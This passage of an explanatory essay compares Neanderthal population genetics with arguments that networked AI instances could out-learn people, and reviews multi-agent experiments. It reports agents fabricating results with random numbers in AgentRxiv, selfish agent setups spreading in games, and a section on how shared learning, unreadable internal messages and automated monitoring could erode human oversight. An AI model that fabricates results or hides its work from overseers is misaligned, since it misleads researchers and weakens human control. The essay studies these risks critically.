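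Thorin's age is also uncertain. His mitochondrial DNA has so few mutations that it looks about 100,000 years old, twice the age suggested by other methods. Either his maternal line mutated at an unusual rate or he lived much earlier than his excavators think. If he lived earlier, it was soon after the split, and his population had been isolated for much less than 50,000 years.

### Two readings of the last European Neanderthals

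Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how well connected late Neanderthals were. In one, Charoula Fotiadou, Cosimo Posth and colleagues studied maternal lineages using mitochondrial DNA from 59 Neanderthals. Of the 22 late Neanderthals with enough data, 20 belonged to a single branch that began to diversify about 65,000 years ago. The exceptions were Thorin and a Neanderthal from Les Cottés, both from France. The effective size of the maternal population began to fall sharply about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point around 42,000 years ago.

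Posth thinks that as the ice advanced, Neanderthals in northern Europe died out instead of moving south, according to Live Science's *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'*. The descendants of the survivors in southwestern France were genetically alike but made quite different things in different places. Posth concludes that late Neanderthal groups "were not highly connected with each other", so each became more inbred and developed its own culture.

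Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France within roughly the last 52,500 years. They found no sign of the mating between close relatives seen in the Altai, and inferred that these Neanderthals lived in larger or better-connected groups. Most of the 27 were more closely related to each other than to late Neanderthals elsewhere in Europe. Leiden University's *New Nature study reveals surprising diversity among Europe's last Neandertals* describes them as a network of interconnected communities.

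Bossoms Mesa and colleagues also tested whether harmful mutations had built up over time, as they might in a shrinking, inbred population, and found no such build-up. *Q&A: Where did the Neanderthals go?* had raised the possibility of a "mutational meltdown", based partly on the Altai girl whose parents were as closely related as half-siblings. Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, says in the Institute of Natural Sciences' *No signs of genetic poverty among the last Neandertals of North-Western Europe* (2026) that the picture from Siberia "cannot simply be applied to all Neandertals".

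These findings can mostly be reconciled, because they concern different times and distances:

- **Time.** The dominance of one maternal lineage goes back to events around 65,000 years ago. Runs of homozygosity longer than 2.5 cM reflect roughly the last 1,200 years before a person was born. A population can pass through a severe bottleneck, grow again and exchange partners freely, yet still have little variety because its founders had little.
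- **Distance.** Groups in Belgium and northern France may have met often while having little contact with groups in Spain or the Caucasus. That would fit the close relationships within the region.
- **The final decline.** The best genome in Bossoms Mesa's study comes from a woman who lived at Goyet, in Belgium, about 45,000 years ago. If the population collapsed from 44,500 years ago, she was born too early for her genome to record it.

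The claims conflict on one point. Posth expects late groups to have been inbred, but those in Belgium and France apparently were not, at least to the degree seen in the Altai. For that region, nuclear DNA is the more direct evidence. But only one of the 27 has a high-coverage genome, and Skov and colleagues warn that runs of homozygosity are harder to detect in sparse data. The Institute also acknowledges that all Neanderthals had very limited genetic diversity and that the results do not rule out that small numbers made them vulnerable.

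Some of Fotiadou's own results fit poorly with Posth's interpretation. The late lineages show no geographic pattern, but if groups had been isolated for thousands of years, neighboring individuals should usually have had similar maternal lineages and distant ones different lineages. The people from Goyet, who lived within about 4,000 years of each other, had nearly all the maternal diversity known from late Neanderthals across Europe. Movement between groups could have produced this, but so could a rapid expansion that carried the same few lineages everywhere. Goyet is also unusual because other Neanderthals butchered some of the people found there, and the victims may have come from different groups.

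Massilani's comparison of nuclear DNA gave a similar result. The fixation index between the woman from Goyet and the one from Vindija, over 900 kilometers apart, was close to zero. Either the populations had exchanged partners or they had separated too recently to become genetically different. Neither explanation fits a Europe full of groups that had been isolated since long before *Homo sapiens* arrived.

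Posth's cultural argument, that varied Neanderthal tools are evidence their makers seldom met, is weaker still. Neighboring groups can meet and marry while keeping different customs, as the Swabian beads and the Gravettian ornaments suggest for *Homo sapiens*.

Fernando Villanea, a geneticist who took no part in the study, told Live Science that Neanderthals in the north repeatedly died out in particular places, which others later resettled. Massilani and colleagues report a possible case in the Altai, where a population from the west replaced the older one without detectable mixing, perhaps because the older one was already gone. Premo and Kuhn simulated this pattern, in which a group's culture is lost when the group dies out. The pattern also suggests that struggling Neanderthals could not always join distant partners, or that those partners were struggling too.

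### What maternal DNA misses

Mitochondrial DNA is popular because each cell has many copies of it, so it survives when most other DNA has gone. But a person inherits only one version, so it cannot contain runs of homozygosity and provides no direct evidence of whether someone's parents were related.

Mitochondrial DNA also follows only one line of descent among thousands. A woman who has only sons passes on half of her nuclear DNA to each of them, but her maternal lineage ends with them. Maternal lineages therefore disappear by chance faster than the nuclear DNA of the people who carried them. In some of the people they studied, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found nuclear DNA from a lineage older than the split among late Neanderthals. Older groups therefore contributed more DNA to the last Neanderthals than the almost complete replacement of maternal lineages would suggest.

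Customs about which partner moves can also distort estimates of contact between groups. If women join their partners' groups, as they probably did at Chagyrskaya, maternal lineages spread widely even when men stay where they were born, but if men move instead, maternal lineages can remain local in a well-connected population. Mitochondrial DNA alone therefore cannot distinguish a change in these customs from a change in the amount of contact.

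The estimate of a Neanderthal decline after 44,500 years ago has a related weakness. The method assumes one well-mixed population, so a breakup into separate groups can look like a fall in numbers. If that is what happened, Neanderthals would have lost contact with each other before their numbers fell.

### Which genomes could decide the matter

The most useful new genomes would come from Neanderthals who lived between 44,500 and 40,000 years ago. If long runs of homozygosity became more common then, the last groups were losing access to partners. If the runs stayed as rare as at Goyet, isolation probably played little part in the collapse, at least in the places sampled.

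Those samples need to come from beyond Belgium and France. Central and eastern Europe matter most, because Burke's habitat maps show the weakest links between Neanderthal areas there. Spain also matters. *Possible Further Evidence of Low Genetic Diversity in the El Sidrón* describes at least 13 Neanderthals who lived about 49,000 years ago and were found in a cave in Asturias. It describes them as a small community with little genetic diversity, in which men stayed with their birth group. Skov and colleagues note that the evidence for men staying is only partial mitochondrial DNA from six adults, and that other researchers dispute it. High-coverage nuclear genomes from several of these people could show whether their parents came from a small, closed population like the one in the Altai.

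Researchers also need to compare genomes from different sites. Two people who share long stretches of DNA had a recent common ancestor, which is how Sümer's team connected Ranis with Zlatý kůň. The same test could directly measure contact between Neanderthals at different caves. Posth points out that nuclear DNA is several hundred times scarcer than mitochondrial DNA, so many bones that suited Fotiadou's study will not contain enough for this test. Denisova 17 was an exception, with enough DNA in a few milligrams of bone for an excellent genome.

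Finally, researchers should apply the same cutoffs for run length to Neanderthals and to *Homo sapiens* who lived in Europe at the same time. If *Homo sapiens* had wider mating networks, they should have fewer long runs and share more long pieces of DNA between distant sites. So far, the evidence supports only the second prediction. People at two *Homo sapiens* sites 230 kilometers apart were related, but they were about as inbred as the Neanderthal from Vindija.

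## The view that networked AI instances would out-learn people collectively

If *Homo sapiens* gained an advantage over the Neanderthals by learning from more people, AI systems might gain one over people in the same way, even if no single instance were more capable than a person. Part of a skill is lost when one person teaches it to another, and a student may need years to learn what an expert knows. A developer can copy a trained model exactly, run thousands of instances at once and use their experience to train the next version. At 25 years per generation, a hundred rounds of learning take people 2,500 years, while a developer that retrained its model every three months would complete them in 25 years.

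### Who makes the argument

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, bases his argument for this view on hardware. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) contrasts digital computers with analog devices, whose knowledge depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. A younger device can learn only by mimicking an older one, and "education is a slow and painful process." Brains have much the same limitation. Thousands of identical digital agents, however, can each study different data and combine what they learn. MIT Sloan quotes Hinton as saying, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it."

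In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea "collective superintelligence". He defined it as a system of many smaller minds, none of them necessarily brilliant, that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many general fields.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), makes a more detailed case. He says the collective advantages of AIs "have nothing to do with raw IQ". He imagines a company staffed entirely by AIs that can do almost anything a person can. The company could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, and put the copies on a thousand projects. A central AI would absorb what all of them learned. Patel quotes Henrich on societies as collective brains and argues that AI firms would have far larger populations and transfer knowledge perfectly. He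 is only 25% sure that real AI firms would work roughly like this. He also says that historical data point to population size as the key to new ideas, but the evidence from toolkits is more mixed.

Patel also compares networked AI with prehistory, whereas Hinton argues from how computers work. In the interview *Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025), Henrich told Patel that the *Homo sapiens* who spread across Eurasia may have been individually less able than Neanderthals, who had larger brains. He called the two populations "two different collective brains". His contrast relied on DNA evidence that European Neanderthals lived in very small groups, but this now looks doubtful for the last Neanderthals in Belgium and France.

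In conversation with Henrich, Patel suggested that people would seem to AIs like the isolated Tasmanians, because the AIs could view the whole internet at once. Henrich agreed that AI had great potential to expand the collective brain, but he called it a tool and said he had no strong opinions. Neither man said that AI would replace people as *Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals.

### How instances can share what they learn

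Instances can share knowledge through four channels, which differ a good deal in how much gets through.

| Channel | What passes | How fast | What is lost | Used today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Everything the model learned in training | Minutes | Anything an instance has learned since | Yes |
| Pooled training updates | Changes to the weights, averaged over many copies | Seconds per update | Rare lessons, which the average dilutes | In training, but not usually while instances work |
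| Notes, code and shared memory | Whatever an instance writes down | Seconds, once another instance finds it | Whatever the writer leaves out or the reader misunderstands | Yes |
| Direct messages | Text, or possibly the model's internal numbers | Seconds | Whatever does not fit in the message | Yes, as text |

#### Copied weights

Every new instance of a model starts with the same weights as the others. If a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can copy them to another computer in under three minutes. The new instance then has every skill the original acquired in training.

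In Henrich's terms, this brings α, the typical loss in copying a skill, close to zero. That improves skill more than having many instances does. For the difficult skill in the earlier example (α = 7 and β = 1), removing the loss adds seven units of skill per generation, while going from 300 learners to 30,000 adds 4.6.

However, exact copying also removes β, the variation that gives learners something better to copy. If α and β are both zero, skill stays constant. Improvement then has to come from differences that arise after copying, for example because instances work on different problems or chance affects their answers.

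Henrich raised a version of this problem in the interview. He said that a huge number of innovations began as copying mistakes, and he worried about a system that was too uniform and had too few shocks, such as pandemics and conflicts, to push it in new directions. As evidence that chance meetings matter too, he pointed to research on Silicon Valley which found that companies were more likely to cite each other's patents if their employees went to the same coffee shops. Patel replied that AI systems' tendency to make things up might be a source of new ideas, and that developers could try out many kinds of AI organization and copy the best. Henrich thought that keeping many different variants might solve the problem. This seems possible, but keeping them gives up some of the uniformity that makes copying so efficient.

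Uniformity does protect against one cause of lost technology. Henrich described how the Dorset people of the Arctic spread out, developed different languages, lost contact and began to lose technology before the Inuit replaced them. AI instances that start from the same weights would not drift apart in this way unless developers trained them separately.

#### Pooled training updates

Hinton's argument depends mainly on this channel. Each copy of the model trains on different data and calculates a change to each weight. The copies then all apply the average of these changes, so they end up identical. If a weight is 0.50 and three copies calculate changes of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04, the average is +0.02 and the weight becomes 0.52 in every copy.

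In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they share what they have learned. A 500-word page of plain text is about 24,000 bits, so a trillion bits would fill about 40 million pages. The comparison exaggerates how much knowledge passes, because most of those bits are tiny adjustments rather than separate facts, but a person could never take in nearly that much from a teacher. Claremont McKenna College reports that Hinton credits this kind of sharing for chatbots' ability to "learn thousands of times more than any one person".

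All the copies receive the same update, so almost nothing is lost in passing it on, but averaging dilutes a change that only a few copies contribute. If one copy in 1,000 computes an increase of 0.1 to a weight and the rest compute no change, the weight rises by only 0.0001. In Henrich's model, by contrast, a single exceptional learner can raise the skill of the whole group. Developers can come closer to this by selecting the most successful attempts and training the model on those.

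Developers routinely pool what copies of a large model learn during training, but instances do not usually pool what they learn while at work. Workday explains that transformers, the design behind most current language models, keep their weights frozen while they process a sequence of text. It quotes Hinton as saying that they lack "fast weights", connections that adapt during use. An instance that solves a hard problem therefore does not make the others better at it, unless it passes on the solution in some other way. The developer may use a record of its work in later training, but any improvement then comes in the next version of the model. Hinton's remark that when one model learns something, all the others know it fits copies in training much better than agents at work.

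#### Notes, code and shared memory

Working instances can record their findings where others will look. This is closer to how people share knowledge, and it has some of the same weaknesses. Writers leave out steps that seem obvious and readers misunderstand, so α is well above zero. β is too, since different readers may do different things with the same note. But unlike a forager's knowledge, a note remains after the instance that wrote it has shut down.

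Less is lost when instances share program code than when they share ordinary notes, because an instance can run a program without understanding it. People also use things they do not fully understand. Henrich described research in which Hadza bow makers could say little about how a different wood would perform, because they had only ever made bows the way they had learned. This kind of knowledge is enough to repeat a design but not always to improve it.

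The amount that an instance can read at once also limits this channel. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, accepts up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in one input, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*. If 30,000 instances each wrote a 1,000-token note every day, one day's notes would total 30 million tokens, and an instance would need 30 full inputs to read them. It would have to search for what it needed or rely on summaries. A large group of AI instances would therefore be only partly connected, unlike the AIs Patel pictures, which can meet everybody at once. Derex and Boyd's experiment suggests that partial connection could help the group invent things if different parts of it were working along different lines.

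#### Direct messages

Unlike notes, messages let the receiver ask questions. Claude Fable 5 can also use parallel subagents, which are instances that work on parts of a job at the same time and report back. Their reports are normally text, so they leave out much of what each subagent found along the way.

Patel expects future models to exchange their internal numbers instead of words, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Copies with identical weights would represent things in the same way, but the firms he imagines would also use specialized copies with different training, which might not interpret each other's numbers as easily. In a footnote, he considers keeping messages short and in words or similar symbols, because having to compress an idea forces the sender to work out what matters. If exchanging internal numbers reduced α to zero, the instances might also become too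 alike to have much new information to share.

### Eighty-two years of running time in a day

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures on the company's own use of AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An agent is an AI instance that carries out tasks, such as writing and testing code, instead of only answering questions.

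If 30,000 instances run for one day, they accumulate 30,000 days of running time, or about 82 years. Because they run around the clock, the total is even larger when measured in human working years. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks works 1,920 hours a year, so the instances' 720,000 hours in a day equal 375 working years.

The count generously assumes that no two instances do the same work, but instances with the same weights are likely to try the same ideas first. If every useful result were found ten times, the 82 years would shrink to about eight. Running time can also overstate learning, because whatever an instance works out is lost when it stops unless one of the four channels passes it on.

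An outside assessment provides a rough check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data and staff at Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. A doubling is large, but far smaller than one would expect if each day of running time were worth 82 years of a good researcher's work. Other researchers cannot easily check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

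Part of the gap may come from work that more instances cannot speed up. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, and relates this to Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the law gives:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

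If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast, the whole job gets done about nine times as fast. Even if that 90% took no time, the job could get done at most ten times as fast. A developer can raise this limit by having people review less, which is one way collective learning among AIs could weaken human control.

### How collective learning could weaken human control

If AI systems improve mainly by sharing what they learn, a developer that tests instances one at a time could underestimate what they can do together. It might find that a model is no better than a skilled person at some dangerous task and still be unprepared for what thousands of instances could achieve by building on each other's work.

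Copying also spreads a model's faults as exactly as its skills. If training gives the model a harmful goal or a habit of hiding its mistakes, every instance has it. A developer can fix every instance it runs by correcting the weights, but it first has to notice the problem.

Problems get harder for people to notice as the volume of work grows, and 30,000 agents accumulate about 575 years of running time in a week. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic screens every action its agents take before they carry it out. In August the screening covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A second system reviews activity afterward. Mint reports that each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Staff also see the work of the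 agents they direct, so people read more than those 50 cases. But most of the checking is automated, and people depend on it to find the cases that matter.

Patel thinks that sharing would remove conflicts of interest inside an AI firm, because every worker would be a copy with the same aims. But he expects conflicts between the firm and its owners to grow, because the AIs would "suddenly know everything" while outside shareholders would know as little about the business as they do now. If the AIs' aims differed from the owners', the owners might not find out in time. Exchanging internal numbers instead of text messages would make this worse, because people cannot read those numbers directly.

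Experts disagree about how likely such an outcome is. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on using AI to speed up AI research. The center's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that progress could accelerate dramatically and produce systems that pose extreme risks, but some participants saw using AI this way as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Hinton is among the more worried, and MIT Sloan reports that he sees AI as a relatively imminent "existential threat".

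### How people could share in the gains

People own the computers that AI instances run on, can read much of what the instances write and can choose their tasks. Neanderthals had no such control over *Homo sapiens*. If people keep this control, the instances may belong to the same collective brain as people instead of forming a rival one.

Patel's comparison with Tasmania is doubtful because people can read what AI instances write, whereas the Tasmanians had no access to what mainlanders knew. If an AI instance discovers a better medicine and writes down how to make it, people can use the medicine and teach others about it, even if they learn more slowly than the instances do. The comparison would fit better if AIs exchanged most of their knowledge in a form that people could not read, or if there were too much of it for them to keep up with.

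People also improve the results by directing the work. Anthropic studied its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that agents do more good work when their users understand the subject better. Henrich is interested in using AI to help groups of people solve problems. He thinks people have an advantage because they care about things and want to invent them.

Owning the network does not guarantee that the gains reach most people. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in which people still set the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic warns that this world could also bring authoritarian surveillance and manipulation tailored to individuals. Even if the network's owners kept their advantage over the AIs, everyone else might fall behind the owners.

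People may also still own the network after they stop understanding it. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, describes companies that still have human boards of directors but effectively no people in management. Such a board could in principle shut the instances down, but it would depend on them to explain what they were doing, and a competitor that reviewed less of its own AI's work could move faster. Competition could therefore push companies to stop reading and directing the work long before they gave up ownership.

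## How groups of AI agents learn together in practice

Groups of networked AI instances can learn more than groups of people only if they build on each other's discoveries. Experiments published since 2024 suggest that they sometimes do. Agents with a shared record of earlier work usually make more progress than agents without one. However, most of these experiments used ten agents or fewer, and adding agents made results worse on some tasks. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, so thousands of copies may be no more useful than a much smaller group of independent agents.

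### Laboratories that read each other's papers

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, set up a server where AI agents could post research papers and read those of other agents. Each "laboratory" was a team of agents that reviewed earlier work, ran an experiment and wrote it up. The agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini and had to find better ways of prompting a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, to solve MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

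| Arrangement | Problems solved with the best technique |
|---|---|
| No special technique | 70.2% |
| One laboratory that could not read its own earlier papers | 73.8% |
| One laboratory that could read them | 78.2% |
| Three laboratories that could read each other's papers | 79.8% |

Most of the gain came from memory rather than contact between laboratories, since a single laboratory that could read its own old papers had gained eight points. Averages are a fairer measure of what contact added. Three further laboratories working alone averaged 77.4%, while the three that shared papers averaged 78.7%. The difference is six or seven problems out of 500, which could be due to chance.

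Sharing saved time. The connected laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. If each connected laboratory wrote seven, the three wrote about 21 between them, so sharing saved hardly any work. The three also cost about $280 to run, three times as much as one.

The agents invented some of their results, including by writing programs that printed random numbers in place of real measurements. Schmidgall and Moor therefore had people check the code and output before accepting any score. Without those checks, later papers could have built on false results. The single laboratory's best technique also raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 74.9% to 81.6%, so its success was not just luck on one test.

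Other experiments isolate the effect of contact better. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) compared two agents that shared their results with two that did not. The pair that shared improved faster and reached higher scores on average, but each setup was run only three times.

In *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents tried to improve a training program without seeing each other's work. Five found the same first improvement within their first two experiments, and the group used roughly a third of its budget on repeats. The agents that made further progress took separate paths, and the group could not combine their findings because it had no shared record.

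*CORAL* (2026) tracked how often four agents used each other's work. In a task to make code run in fewer processor cycles, 36% of attempts started from another agent's version. These attempts led to an improvement 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, and accounted for 66% of new records. Agents presumably chose the most promising versions to build on, so part of this advantage may come from starting with better code, whoever wrote it.

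### Who sees which discovery

Derex and Boyd's experiment with students and virtual medicines suggested that partly connected groups can invent more than fully connected ones. Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, tried a similar comparison with six copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The agents played Little Alchemy 2, a game where players start with air, earth, fire and water and combine items to make new ones. In some groups, every agent saw all the others' combinations, while in others, agents worked in pairs and occasionally visited another pair.

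The researchers saw no difference between the two kinds of group. Agents were slow to make items that they had seen others make, especially when they had many neighbors, so whom they could see hardly mattered. The partly connected groups did better only when the researchers changed the rules so that each new item went straight to every connected agent. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may learn from their neighbors more readily. But the result shows that connected agents do not necessarily learn from each other.

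Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, used the same game to study both what agents share and whom they share it with. Their main experiment had ten simulated players whose choices followed a model of human play. A central program had access to what every player owned and had tried, and selected which discoveries to send to whom. The researchers had a language model write and refine many such programs. Groups using the best program discovered 37% more items than groups using the best standard network.

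The researchers then kept the timing and number of messages from the most successful programs but chose the contents at random. The average number of discoveries fell from 88 to 67, about the same as with no sharing. The successful programs had sent players recent discoveries that the players could use immediately. Some also sent players warnings about failed combinations, or kept subgroups apart early in the game and shared between them later. When Gemini 3.0 Flash controlled the players, the programs' advantage was 16%.

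A developer can in principle search the records of every AI instance and send each finding where it is most useful. No forager could know what everyone else in the region knew, so this could give AI groups an advantage over human ones. Doing this would be harder in research than in the game, where every combination either works or fails and the players find out immediately.

### Keeping only what works

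Agents benefit from shared findings only if the findings are correct. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) had small language models solve mathematics problems, check each other's solutions, store those that passed and train on them. Average gains over the original models ranged from 8.8 to 18.9 points. Tests that removed parts of the system suggested that peer checking mattered most, and that training on the stored solutions sustained the improvement from round to round.

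Zhuang's system is closer to Hinton's picture of digital learning than the other experiments, because what the agents learn ends up in their weights. However, small models have a lot of room to improve, and mathematical solutions are easier to check than most discoveries.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) similarly found that exchanging results while still searching helped agents most when they had enough computing time to build on those results and an objective way to score them. Communication may help less when agents cannot tell whether they are making progress, which is common in research.

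*TerraLingua* (2026) describes simulated societies in which AI agents extended each other's creations over time. This happened when pressure from the environment, limits on what agents could process and a store of shared objects reinforced one another. Large numbers of agents, intelligence and creativity were not enough by themselves to produce cumulative culture.

In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages and passed some of them on to new agents that could not have constructed them alone, much as a young hunter inherits an arrow design. Such languages also create a safety problem, because people may be unable to monitor agents that use them.

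*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a much larger system, in which some ten thousand agents have done research at one time or another. A few hundred lead agents propose projects, and AI judges score the proposals. Each lead agent that wins funding directs a group of about a hundred others. One laboratory in the system reported that growing a language model from a smaller trained one achieved the same quality with about 30% less computing. Other laboratories tested the claim and did not all agree.

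The disagreement is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the laboratories were not simply repeating each other. But the system is weak evidence that large networks of agents learn faster. Nobody outside the system had reviewed its papers, and a person wrote each new call for proposals after seeing what the laboratories had found. Asaria and colleagues had also not yet compared the system with independent agents given the same amount of computing. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity evaluation, so agents already communicate on a far larger scale than in most of these experiments.

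### When more agents help and when they hurt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with groups of up to four. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some groups the agents worked independently, in some they had a coordinator, in some they debated, and in some they had a coordinator and could also message each other directly. Each group got the same total number of steps as a single agent.

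| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with a group, from worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate, so an 81% gain in financial analysis means success rose from 35% to 63%. The average change across all tasks and types of group was −0.3%.

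Financial analysis divides up well among agents, because one can read a company's filings while another follows the news. Crafting an object in Minecraft does not, because each step depends on the one before. In one example, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the materials and a third made the object, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

Kim and colleagues found that groups usually stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the problems, because there was less left to gain and coordination still used up steps. This rule is rough, since the statistical model behind it explains a little over a third of the variation in performance, and the software and command-line tests used only 20 problems for each combination of model and group type. If the rule holds, better models will gain less from working in groups on today's tasks, but developers will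 also give them harder tasks.

These results are weaker evidence against the claim about networked AI than they seem. The researchers tested whether dividing a fixed amount of computing among several agents helps, whereas Patel imagines a company adding thousands of instances, with enough computing for all of them. Such a company might accept a group that used computing inefficiently if it finished sooner. The experiment also measured performance on separate problems, so it is poor evidence about what a group could learn over months.

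Coordination takes more resources as groups grow. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the number of tokens used per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups. Token use does not measure the quality of the resulting websites.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, sorted 1,642 records of agents at work in seven multi-agent systems into 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The failures came from poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the 2025 study's conclusion that better models "will be insufficient" to solve all these problems, because even capable agents can fail in a badly organized group. A catalog of failures cannot show whether a single agent would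 have done better, and newer models may fail in different ways.

Agents can also learn harmful behavior from each other. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games where everyone gains from cooperation but each player is tempted to exploit the others. Simulated users copied the agent setups that had earned the most. In groups of 64, selfish setups took over in all three games and left the group worse off. In groups of four, cooperation partly survived in two of the games. Copying the best performer builds skill in Henrich's model, but it can spread selfish behavior if success comes at others' expense. This is more likely to matter for agents with competing owners than for copies working for one company.

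### Copies that make the same mistakes

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that both models in a pair answered incorrectly. Two closely related models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Another pair, with no publicly known connection, did so 99.87% of the time. More accurate models tended to agree more often on their errors, so models may become less independent as they improve.

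Voting doesn't remove mistakes that most voters share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Models that all get a question wrong do not always choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on only one of these questions, and 36 chose the same wrong answer on six others. These studies compared different models, and copies of one model given the same prompt are likely to be at least as similar in their errors.

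A formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of a large group. Suppose that each of n instances estimates some quantity and that their errors have a variance of σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two instances. The variance of the average estimate is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, the same formula as for a family that draws food from several places. The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives the number of independent instances that would be just as accurate:

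effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 10 instances | 100 instances | 30,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

As an illustration, if the correlation ρ were 0.1, the 30,000 agents working on Anthropic's platform would be worth about 10 independent ones. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so adding more copies soon stops helping. The agreement rates in the studies cannot be used directly as ρ, because two models that choose wrong answers at random will sometimes choose the same one.

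The formula applies when a group averages its judgments, but not when agents divide up a search. If 30,000 instances each test a different chemical, they test 30,000 chemicals, even if they would all have made the same wrong guess about which one works. One success is enough if somebody can recognize it. On 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a reliable way to identify the right answer would have made the group far better than its best member.

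Instances that choose for themselves what to try may still choose the same ideas. Asaria and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which only about 200 of 4,000 research ideas from language models (5%) were not duplicates. A coordinator can stop agents from repeating each other's experiments, as a shared record would have done in *AutoScientists*, but it cannot assign an idea that no agent in the group has come up with.

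### Ways to make copies differ

Developers can try to make instances less alike, and how much this would help depends partly on how alike they already are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give very similar answers even to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time gave answers that fell into just two clusters.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reexamined this claim. Several kinds of analysis contradicted the two clusters. The researchers also objected that the original study had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which would be less alike anyway. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but much of the original effect came from the models answering the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open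 whether the hivemind is real.

They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. Prompts are the easiest way to vary instances, and a developer could tell some to look for neglected ideas and others to criticize popular ones. But more varied answers are not necessarily more useful, since a group could produce many different bad ideas.

Using several models should help with some errors. But even models with no known connection can share most of their errors, so a developer would have to measure the correlation rather than assume that models from different companies err independently. Giving instances different tools and data could help more, because an instance that runs a laboratory experiment or reads private records can learn something that was not in any model's training.

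Experience also makes copies differ. The agents in *AutoScientists* started with the same idea but later took separate paths. In *CORAL*, the average overlap between two agents' strategies was 0.43 on the code task and 0.31 on another, measured with the Jaccard index that archaeologists use for beads. If two agents tried equally many strategies, an overlap of 0.43 means they had about 60% of them in common. That leaves some variety to combine, though probably much less than between bands that had been apart for generations.

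### Where the comparison with foragers holds and fails

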